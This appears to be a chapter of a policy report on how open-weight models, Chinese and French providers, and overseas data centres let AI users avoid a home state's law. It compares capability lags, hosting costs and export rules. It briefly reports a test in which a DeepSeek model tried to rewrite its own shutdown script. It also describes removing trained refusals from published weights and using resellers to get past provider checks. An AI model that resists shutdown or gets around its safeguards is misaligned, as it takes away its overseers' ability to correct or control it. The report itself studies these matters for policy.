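When a developer publishes its model's weights, customers can avoid the law of the developer's home state even if the developer stays there. The home state can require tests before release, forbid the release, or punish a careless one. But once the weights are published, anyone can copy, alter and run them, and neither the developer nor its government can withdraw the copies. The law can still bind the model's hosts and users, but both may be in a permissive state.

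### What the maker loses by publishing

A developer that rents out a model can restrict it through training, which shapes the weights, and through the service around it, such as filters on requests and answers, account checks and logs. People who download the published weights get only the restrictions from training. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, in a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 per cent of the time with the provider's filters on and 40 per cent of the time without them.

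Refusals that a developer trains into a model travel with its weights, but people who hold the weights can remove those refusals. This is a serious problem for law-following AI, because an open-weight agent refuses unlawful orders only as long as its owner wants it to. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest chips that run only certified agents. These would help, but companies could still run uncertified agents on the chips they have already bought.

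A developer can also try to leave out a dangerous ability. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, deliberately limited the ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). It is unclear how much this achieved. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model scored 64 per cent on a cybersecurity index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, up from 41 per cent for its predecessor. This approach would not stop the lender, because a developer could not remove the ability to assess a loan application without ruining the model for ordinary office work.

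Copyright licences give makers some legal control after publication. *중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로* (김, 2026) reviews the licences of several Chinese open-weight models. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months needs a separate contract to sell access to the model. Baidu's licence for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, published in November, excludes South Korea, the EU and the UK, and the exclusion also covers derived models and their output. MiniMax excluded the same places and the United States from the licence for an image model. It cited national AI rules, copyright and content safety, and said it cannot control compliance once outsiders run and modify a model.

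So strict laws in importing states have had an odd effect, because these makers responded by excluding those states. Other releases suggest less of an effect. Tencent excluded South Korea from the licence for a preview model in April but put no regional limits on the full version in July. A licence also restrains only users who fear a lawsuit. The lender's new company is in a permissive state that the licence may not exclude, and the maker may never learn what the company is running.

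Export law provides even less control over open-weight models. The AI Diffusion Rule covered only unpublished weights, and China's proposed controls on AI exports would exempt technology that is already public.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in capability in 2026 mostly fall between three and ten months. If the lag were many years, few people would switch to open-weight models to escape a law.

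Epoch AI (2026) finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one index and measures how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November, so the closed frontier had passed Kimi's level five to eight months earlier. That is longer than the average, but Epoch's margin of error for Kimi runs from about 148 to 159, wide enough to change the estimated lag by months.

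The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Its method comes from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimated the capability of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks, using a scale on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time.

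Epoch's and CAISI's estimates differ partly because they compare different things. Epoch averages the lag of the best open-weight models from any country over several months. CAISI's figure comes from one Chinese model, although CAISI finds a similar gap between the US and Chinese frontiers in general.

The choice of tests probably matters more. Developers can train for public benchmarks, deliberately or not, but not for tests they have never seen. DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on a public set of science questions and by 34 on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose, the model looked only about two months behind.

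*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Its method can overstate a given model's lag. When an open-weight model passes several thresholds at once, the analysis counts the delay for each, including those that closed models passed long before. It therefore recorded a ten-month gap for Kimi K2.5, which was closer to the frontier than that. Still, private tests are the better guide for anyone who wants to use a model for work its developer did not anticipate.

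The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber abilities and about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for cyber abilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) illustrates such a gap with results from a joint test in July. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never turned one into full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 attack steps on average, against 28.5 for the best US models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts,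 and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

Open-weight models catch up with closed ones after several months, which limits what a home state can gain by withdrawing a closed model. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model, took 177 days to match the benchmark level of Claude Fable 5, the model that Commerce cut off in June. One index cannot show that the two are equally capable at everything, but a permanent ban on Fable 5 would probably have denied foreigners that general level of ability for about half a year.

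### Four leading open-weight models at the end of 2026

| Model | Maker | Home state | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 4 November 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | April 2026 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | late October 2026 |
| Ergo | Amazon | United States | 1 December 2026 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably the strongest of the four. EconoTimes puts it 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on Artificial Analysis's general index. Lim and Wen (2026) observe in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* that the best American models are mostly closed and comparable Chinese ones mostly open, but the table shows that China is not the only source of open models. If China banned publication, the lender could still download a French or American model. All three home states would have to restrict future releases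 to cut the lender off from new open models, and even then it could keep any model it already had.

### Who builds on open weights?

South Korea has some of the best evidence on how far open-weight models have spread. Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, examined developer activity, app use and company surveys for the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea. *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026) describes the main count, of 1,845 models that Korea-linked accounts published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January and August 2026. All were derivatives, meaning they were adapted from existing models. Developers based 49.3 per cent on Chinese models, 35.9 per cent on American ones and 14.9 per cent on Korean ones. The Chinese share was 1.2 per cent in 2023 and 22 per cent in 2025.

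Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 864 of the derivatives, or about 95 per cent of those with a Chinese base. Open-weight development is therefore highly concentrated too, but this gives China much less power than Commerce had over Anthropic. China could order Alibaba to stop publishing new versions, but the Korean developers would keep the versions they already have. Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, quotes an industry official who worries about sanctions and sudden licence changes. These could disrupt a company that wants to stay within the law, even though its copy of the model would still work.

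The count measures what developers publish rather than what businesses use, so a student's experiment counts as much as a model with a million users. None of the 102 small and medium-sized companies in Choi's survey reported using Chinese AI services, according to 李 and 唐 (2026), in *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模*. But 14 of the 57 individual developers whose code Choi examined had worked with Chinese models. These results could both be accurate, because a company may buy a Korean product without knowing that its maker started from Qwen. Even Naver Cloud, a large Korean company, lost its place in the government's programme for home-grown AI this year because it had used parts of a Qwen model.

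Criminals use open-weight models too. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

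This is some of the most direct evidence that people with a strong reason to avoid controls do turn to open-weight models. Resold access also let some attackers avoid the controls on closed models while still using those models. The finding does not separate the two routes, so it cannot show how many attacks required open weights.

Open-weight models lag in cyber abilities but can still do harm. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

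### What it costs to run a model yourself

The main reply in defense of the concentration argument is that the largest open-weight models are free to download but expensive to run, so most users will rent them from hosts, which the law can regulate.

Memory is the main obstacle. To answer at a useful speed, a model needs all its parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, in fast memory. If each takes one byte, a trillion parameters need 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so a model of that size, such as Mistral Large 4, would almost fill a server with eight of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need at least 20 chips, which takes three such servers. It uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, but this reduces only the arithmetic, not the memory required, because the next token may use different parameters.

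The table uses a rental price of $3 an hour for an H200, though actual prices vary. Storing each parameter in half a byte would roughly halve the memory needed, usually with some loss of quality. The small model in the last row is stored that way.

| Model | Memory for weights | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 1,000 GB | 8 H200s | about $210,000 a year |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 GB | 24 H200s | about $630,000 a year |
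| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | an ordinary laptop | perhaps $1,500, once |

Suppose the lender's agent reads 20,000 tokens for each loan application and writes 2,000. Franzen lists Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so each application would cost about 6 cents. The lender would have to process more than 10 million applications a year before its own servers became cheaper. Moonshot can charge so little because it shares its chips among many customers, while a lender's private servers would sit idle for much of the day.

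Most users therefore have good reason to rent, and many of the hosts are American. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) cites an investor who says Fireworks AI, a California company that runs Chinese open-weight models for large businesses, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. US officials could require Fireworks to identify its customers or refuse certain uses, but they cannot control Moonshot's decision to publish.

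But a host has less power over its customers than the developer of a closed model does. A customer who loses access to Claude has to switch to a different model, adjust its software and accept that the new model may perform worse. If Fireworks cut the lender off, the lender could rent the same weights from another host and get nearly identical results. To prevent that, the rules would have to cover almost every adequate host, and there are far more of those than frontier developers.

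The lender could also avoid hosts by buying a server. That would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which is a lot for a small business. 김 quotes an industry official who thinks even Korea's national models, with 250 to 750 billion parameters, would be a burden for small companies to run. The cost is much less of an obstacle for a lender whose whole business depends on a forbidden practice, or for a criminal group with a steady income.

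The lender may not need a large model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. If last year's frontier models could assess loan applications adequately, a well-equipped desktop computer could probably do so now. No developer or host would be involved, and a regulator would have to find the lender itself. The cost of self-hosting is therefore a good reason to expect most use of large open-weight models to go through suppliers, but it does little to stop users from switching to smaller models they can run themselves.

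### Makers can stop publishing

A home state could also wait for its developers to stop releasing weights, or make them stop. DeepSeek took a step toward stopping on 3 December, when it published a policy that requires separate approvals for releasing a model's weights and for offering the model as a service.

The policy covers four risks, which are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek tests any model it plans to publish without the safeguards of its own service and gives it a level for each risk, as 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) explains:

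- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek can publish them after a routine assessment.
- L2 models match or exceed that model but remain below the world's best. They need a further analysis of whether they come close to certain red lines.
- L3 models match or exceed the world's best. DeepSeek will not publish them unless the analysis shows an adequate, documented margin of safety.

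*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that an internal ethics committee at DeepSeek must approve the publication of any L2 or L3 model. The policy document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, so it is uncertain whether the policy will stand.

Even if it does, the rule is the company's own and depends on what competitors do. A model counts as L1 if a stronger one is already open, presumably because publishing the weaker one adds little danger. If Moonshot releases a more capable open model, DeepSeek's next model may drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. Even if several cautious companies had the same policy, the least cautious maker could still set the limit for everyone.

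Other companies have held back models, probably for commercial reasons. Meta's open Llama models were the base for 13.8 per cent of the Korean derivatives, but according to Epoch AI's data, Meta offers Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only through its own service. Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus the same way. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, warned in July that Chinese makers might close their models once openness had served its purpose. Alibaba has not closed all its models. In August it published a larger Qwen model, with conditions for high-revenue companies.

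Chip controls may also slow the supply of open-weight models. EconoTimes reported in late November that US limits on advanced computing could stretch the time between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year or more. This would widen the lag without any rule about publication, and the controls apply to the part of the supply chain where the United States and its allies are strongest.

None of this affects models that people already have, and those can still improve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with more training, and Franzen reports that this raised the model's score on a test of computer tasks from 13 to 67 per cent in about three months. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can attempt something similar. Harvey, a legal AI company, and the agent company Genspark are already building their own models on Chinese open weights, according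 to Yicai Global. The lender would need much less than that, because assessing a loan application will be about as hard in 2028 as it is now.

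## Do Chinese and other non-US providers offer a way out?

The lender can avoid US developers without running a model itself by buying access over the internet from a company based in another country, such as DeepSeek in China or Mistral in France. A different government can then give orders to its supplier, but the lender would gain little from the switch if that government had suitable rules and applied them to services sold abroad.

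### China's rules for AI services

China regulates chatbots more closely than the United States does. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and take steps to prevent discrimination. If providers discover that a customer is using the service for something illegal, Article 14 requires them to warthe customer, limit or end the service, and report the matter to the authorities.

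This duty is closer to what O'Keefe and colleagues want than anything in the US frontier laws. It applies only once the provider discovers the misuse, and it does not require the model to refuse. But it does make the provider responsible for acting on violations of ordinary conduct rules. If someone in Shanghai used a public chatbot to run an illegal lending business and the provider found out, the provider would have to intervene.

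The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China and, according to China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures*, exempt technologies aimed at users outside China. DeepSeek could therefore serve the lender's new company without any duty under Article 14. Its terms of use forbid illegal activity, so it could close the account, but the Measures would not require it to.

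Article 20 also lets the Chinese authorities protect the public in China by blocking services from abroad that do not meet Chinese requirements. People abroad who use Chinese services have no equivalent protection.

Some Chinese rules do affect foreign users, because developers build them into the model. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models it tested. CAISI belongs to a rival government and has an interest in that result, but the result fits Bradford's idea of non-divisibility, since training a second model without the political restrictions would cost money. A duty to suspend lawbreaking customers is much easier to confine to one country.

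A general AI law might change this. China's legislature put one on its 2025 and 2026 work plans, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that the legislature has published no official draft.

### The October 2026 draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, could need a licence. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above that size. The draft would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on sensitive national data and behind agents designed for uses such as national defence.

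For most models, the answer depends on how the foreign customer gets access. China's commerce ministry (2026) said in a published interview that the test is whether restricted technology moves out of China.

| How a restricted model becomes available abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a programming interface, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
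| Installed on servers abroad | Licence required |
| Installed on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| As a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Already public through an open-source release | Outside the controls |

The first row matters most to the lender, because it could rent Kimi K3 from Moonshot without either company needing an export licence, whatever kind of loans it made. US export law has a similar gap for remote use, but many members of Congress consider it a mistake and have voted to close it. The Chinese ministry chose its exclusion deliberately. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the exclusion could let developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while the government gains more oversight of technology transfers.

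The ministry says the authorities would approve open-source releases almost as soon as developers file the paperwork. But even an automatic licence would give the government advance notice of each release and a procedure it could later make slower or stricter. The proposal has not stopped large releases so far. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, well above the 2-trillion threshold, while the ministries were still accepting comments.

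The comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries have not yet announced a final list. Until they do, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this process for open releases and overseas licensing. The registration duty also applies when a foreign company takes control of listed technology in China, so it could give officials early warning of another sale like that of Manus to Meta.

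China may also restrict access. AsiaOne reports that by July officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit foreigners' use of the most advanced Chinese models. Such a limit would resemble the US order against Anthropic in June and would do just as little to enforce the law of the lender's country.

### Mistral and EU law

A customer who chooses Mistral gets a supplier with stricter duties. Mistral sells its models in the EU, so it must meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. If it offers the same model to the lender in a permissive state, the lender gets a product that already meets those requirements.

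The EU's data protection law also applies to Mistral's handling of personal data for customers abroad, because Mistral is established in France. Mistral has to keep a foreign lender's files secure, for example. But the law's restriction on fully automated decisions binds the company that decides on the loan. According to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company outside the EU does not become subject to the whole law merely because it hires a data processor in the EU. A lender with no borrowers or offices in the EU could therefore use a French model to make decisions that EU law would restrict for a lender in France.

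If the lender's borrowers do live in the EU, the restriction applies whether the lender uses a French, Chinese or American model. Switching to Mistral would only give the EU a provider based in its own territory to question about the lender. Mistral also uses Nvidia's chips, so the US government could still restrict Mistral's supply of new ones.

### Italy's case against DeepSeek

Italy tried to apply EU law to DeepSeek, which had no office there. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they used it for training. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called the reply completely insufficient,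 ordered them to limit their processing of Italian users' data immediately, and opened an investigation.

DeepSeek's legal argument was weak because EU data protection law covers services offered to people in the EU, even free ones, and DeepSeek had been offering an app in the Italian app stores. The law would not have applied just because Europeans could open its website.

The order was harder to enforce than to justify. New users could no longer get the app from the official stores, but people who had already installed it could keep using it, and at first many Italians could still open the website. The data was on servers in China, which the Garante had no power to inspect. No fine or final decision has been reported.

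The Garante had more success with OpenAI in 2023, when it ordered a similar restriction on ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked Italian users itself, changed its privacy notices and age checks, and restored access after about four weeks. OpenAI had a business in Europe to protect, which probably mattered more than the wording of the order.

A second Italian regulator also had more success with DeepSeek. In June 2025 the competition and consumer authority began investigating whether the company warned users clearly enough that its answers might be false. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. DeepSeek was therefore willing to negotiate with one Italian authority even though it had told another that European law did not apply to it. But better warnings cost little, while keeping Italians' data out of China could require new servers.

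South Korea's data protection regulator also obtained some cooperation from DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads there in February 2025, admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law, and returned in April with a revised privacy policy. Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to stop unlawful transfers of data to China or withdraw its app. When it did neither, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google in June 2025 as illegal content, which left the two US companies to decide whether to remove it.

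App stores give importing states some power over a Chinese service that people use on their phones, but they would not help against the lender, because the lender's software sends requests straight to the provider's servers. The lender's own country could order its internet companies to block DeepSeek, but the new company is in a permissive state and does not use those networks.

Importing states can also penalise providers for having no representative in the EU. In July 2026 the Garante fined the US company behind Character.AI €158,000, partly because it had been late to appoint one, according to Borsa Italiana's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026). A representative gives the regulator a contact in the EU but does not bring the company's money or servers there.

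China may also object to foreign investigations of its companies. In August 2026 its justice ministry found that the EU had exercised improper extraterritorial jurisdiction when it investigated the retailer JD.com under its subsidy rules, according to a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026). A similar finding in a data protection case could make it harder for a company like DeepSeek to cooperate.

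### Where people use DeepSeek

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, estimates DeepSeek's market share by country. The estimates are highest in countries where OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT.

| Country | DeepSeek's estimated share | ChatGPT officially available in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | No |
| Belarus | 56% | No |
| Cuba | 49% | No |
| Russia | 43% | No |
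| Iran | 25% | No |
| Syria | 23% | No |
| Ethiopia, Niger, Uganda and Zimbabwe | 11–14% | Yes |

Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and is a major investor in OpenAI, and outsiders cannot easily check its estimates. The pattern is plausible, though. The leading US companies would not officially serve people in Russia or Cuba, so people there had a reason to choose DeepSeek even if they were not looking for looser rules. These governments also tend to have closer ties to China, so the absence of American competitors may not explain the whole difference.

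Price also seems to matter, judging by use in Africa. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek's use there was two to four times the level in other regions, and cited its free chatbot and promotion through partners such as Huawei. DeepSeek's share remained low in North America and Europe. These are shares of each country's AI users, so a high percentage can still mean few people in countries where AI use is rare.

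Developers have been quicker to switch. By 11 October, Chinese models had led American ones in weekly use on OpenRouter for 24 consecutive weeks, according to Yicai Global, although their makers earned much less than OpenAI and Anthropic. China Daily's *Chinese AI models gain global users* (2026) reports that the AI startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June. Lindy's chief executive said the change saved millions of dollars and improved performance on many tasks.

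These examples show which models customers chose, but not whose servers ran them. Lindy could have rented DeepSeek V4 from a host in California and stayed within US jurisdiction. Some businesses have a reason to prefer such hosts. Gu Zhaoqin, a lawyer in Shanghai, told Yicai Global that data compliance had become a major obstacle for Chinese developers abroad, partly because foreign regulators and consumers worry about privacy.

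### Customers that US providers refuse

US providers turn away some customers by choice. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking software in China and other unsupported countries from using its models. On 5 September 2025 Anthropic extended its own restrictions to companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, so a Chinese company could no longer get Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic's main stated reasons were that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve competing models. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

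The rule resembles the US chip restrictions based on a buyer's headquarters, but Anthropic adopted it as company policy. It shows that a supplier can block one kind of relocation by checking who owns the customer. In principle, Anthropic could also refuse lenders that moved abroad to avoid a ban. But it would have to know about the ban and the move, and it would have less reason to give up the revenue, because an unlawful lender doesn't threaten US security or Anthropic's own business.

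Excluded customers can also buy access from resellers, which open accounts in permitted countries and pass on requests from customers elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Resale defeats checks on a customer's nationality or ownership, but not refusals trained into the model, because each request still goes to Claude. The lender could use a reseller to hide its identity, but if Claude were trained not to approve loans without a human decision, the lender would still have to trick it.

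### How far do Chinese providers depend on the United States?

Chinese providers need chips to serve their customers as well as to train models. In February 2025, after a surge of new users, DeepSeek stopped letting customers add credit for almost three weeks because it was short of computing capacity. China has a small share of the world's computing power, and its companies rely on chips they rent abroad, which gives the United States some influence over how many people Chinese developers can serve. But a chip shortage would tend to make access slower or more expensive for all customers, not just those who break the law, and the lender could probably pay more for access than a student who wanted help with an essay.

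US developers also say that some Chinese competitors depend on distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The Chinese government rejects such accusations. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who called US claims about AI laboratories' intellectual property "utterly groundless". China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused the United States in July of using baseless pretexts against Chinese companies, after senior US officials said they would investigate them over distillation and might impose sanctions. Anthropic has account records that outsiders lack,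 but it also has a commercial interest in stronger restrictions on its competitors.

Even if Anthropic's figures are right, they do not show how much the Chinese models improved. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a tiny fraction of the text it uses to train a model from scratch. They could matter more in the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. In 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass some of its R1 model's reasoning ability on to smaller models, so MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be a large collection by that standard.

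If distillation explains much of the Chinese developers' progress, the United States could lengthen their lag by stopping it. That would make Chinese models less appealing to people who need the best available system, such as programmers working on hard problems, but it would have little effect on the lender, which does not need the best system.

### One legal order, two or a gap?

The two governments' rules overlap most on a few dangerous uses. China's draft would ban exports of technology that lets AI generate and modify malicious software, and US officials imposed the June order because of hacking risks. AsiaOne reports that in September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. Both governments might therefore try to stop suppliers from helping a criminal group with a cyberattack, although their rules may not cover every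 online service.

Because customers can choose between suppliers, a US rule against helping with unlawful lending would stop a lender only if China and every other state with an adequate provider adopted it too. The United States and China have little incentive to agree on rules for each other's customers while they compete for influence abroad. Lim and Wen report that many analysts see China's new World AI Cooperation Organisation as a rival to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains.

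A customer that needs suppliers in both the US and China is subject to both countries' rules. For example, a Chinese-owned company in Singapore that wants to run an unpublished Chinese model on US chips could need export approval from both governments. The lender, however, needs only one supplier. If it rents from DeepSeek, neither US developer rules nor China's duty to act against unlawful customers would apply to the service. The lender's own country's ban would still apply to loans made to borrowers there, but the regulator would have no supplier it could easily turn to for help enforcing it.

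## Do data centres built in permissive states escape the suppliers' home law?

The lender could also rent computers in a permissive state and run an open-weight model on them. No developer could then refuse or monitor its requests. Concentration could still limit the lender, but only through the company that operates the data centre or through the chips inside.

### Who operates data centres outside the United States?

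Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, gathered public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States and recorded who operated each one, counting any company that ran the site or provided cloud services from it. In 2024 they searched 193 countries with an AI search tool, reviewed every entry by hand, and found projects in 123 countries. The projects, some only planned, include supercomputers and government clouds and represent $360 billion of investment. Few disclose how many chips they have, so Richardson and colleagues use investment as a rough measure of computing power.

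| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Another country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US companies ran less than a fifth of the projects, but these accounted for nearly half of the investment. By these figures, the average US-operated project involved about four times as much investment as the average of the rest. Outside China, Chinese companies ran 6 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 1 per cent of the investment. Richardson and colleagues warn that public information on Chinese projects is poor.

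The biggest weakness is that 53 per cent of projects have no identified operator. US companies' share of investment would be 48 per cent if they ran none of the unattributed projects and 84 per cent if they ran all of them. Their share is about 75 per cent of the investment whose operator is known. Many of the unattributed data centres could suit a customer trying to avoid American operators.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's computing power the US government could claim authority over. They start with an industry estimate that 54 per cent of capacity is in the United States and add 48 per cent of the remainder:

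0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76.

The 54 per cent comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, which are used for much besides AI. Epoch AI's newer customs-based figures put 72 per cent of AI computing power in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If US companies operate 56 per cent of the computing power outside both countries, and none in China, the total comes to about 82 per cent. Both results are rough, and the data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf states announced their largest projects.

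### What can a home state demand of an operator abroad?

A state can give orders to data centre operators headquartered there, so Richardson and colleagues suggest having these operators carry out abroad the record-keeping and enforcement that Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud companies. Unlike export controls, these orders would affect chips already installed in another country.

The host state could forbid the data centre's operator from obeying a foreign order, and its police would have authority over the local staff. Richardson and colleagues therefore expect the United States would need to negotiate with host states, as it has over access to data. If negotiations failed, a company with most of its assets and customers in the United States would probably obey the US government, but it might lose its business in the host country.

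Operators also differ in how much they know about and control their customers' computing. The study's list of US operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power for other companies' servers. It could cut off a tenant's electricity but would not normally know what the servers were doing. Amazon's cloud division controls its customers much more closely. The 48 per cent figure therefore overstates how much computing a rule for cloud companies would cover.

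If the lender rented from Microsoft in Malaysia, a US rule for cloud companies could reach it. If it rented from a Malaysian company, the United States would have to rely on the company's need for American chips. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed chips in every AI project for which they had hardware information.

### The campus in the United Arab Emirates

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, unveiled in May 2025, the largest such project outside the United States. G42 leads the project. It is an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said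 it could serve every government agency and commercial institution in the country.

The campus is in the UAE and Emirati-owned, but its operators and chip vendors are largely American. The United States also made demands before agreeing to supply it. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres.

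In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to receive up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. These would use only a small share of the campus's planned 5 gigawatts. Humain, the Saudi government's AI company, plans to use up to 84 megawatts for about 27,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly 3 kilowatts each. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 110 megawatts, a little over 2 per cent of the planned capacity, and the UAE would need far more American chips to use the rest.

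The United States made those chips easier to obtain in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the new BIS rule, which keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips in the UAE but exempts three groups:

- Emirati government agencies, though not state-owned companies.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.
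- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.

After that date, G42 and Core42 will have to apply again unless they have become "U.S. companies", a phrase the rule does not define. An Emirati company would therefore have to become American to keep its easy access to chips, and the United States could then give orders to the operator as well as the chip supplier. This is close to the opposite of jurisdiction shopping, in which an American company would move to a permissive state.

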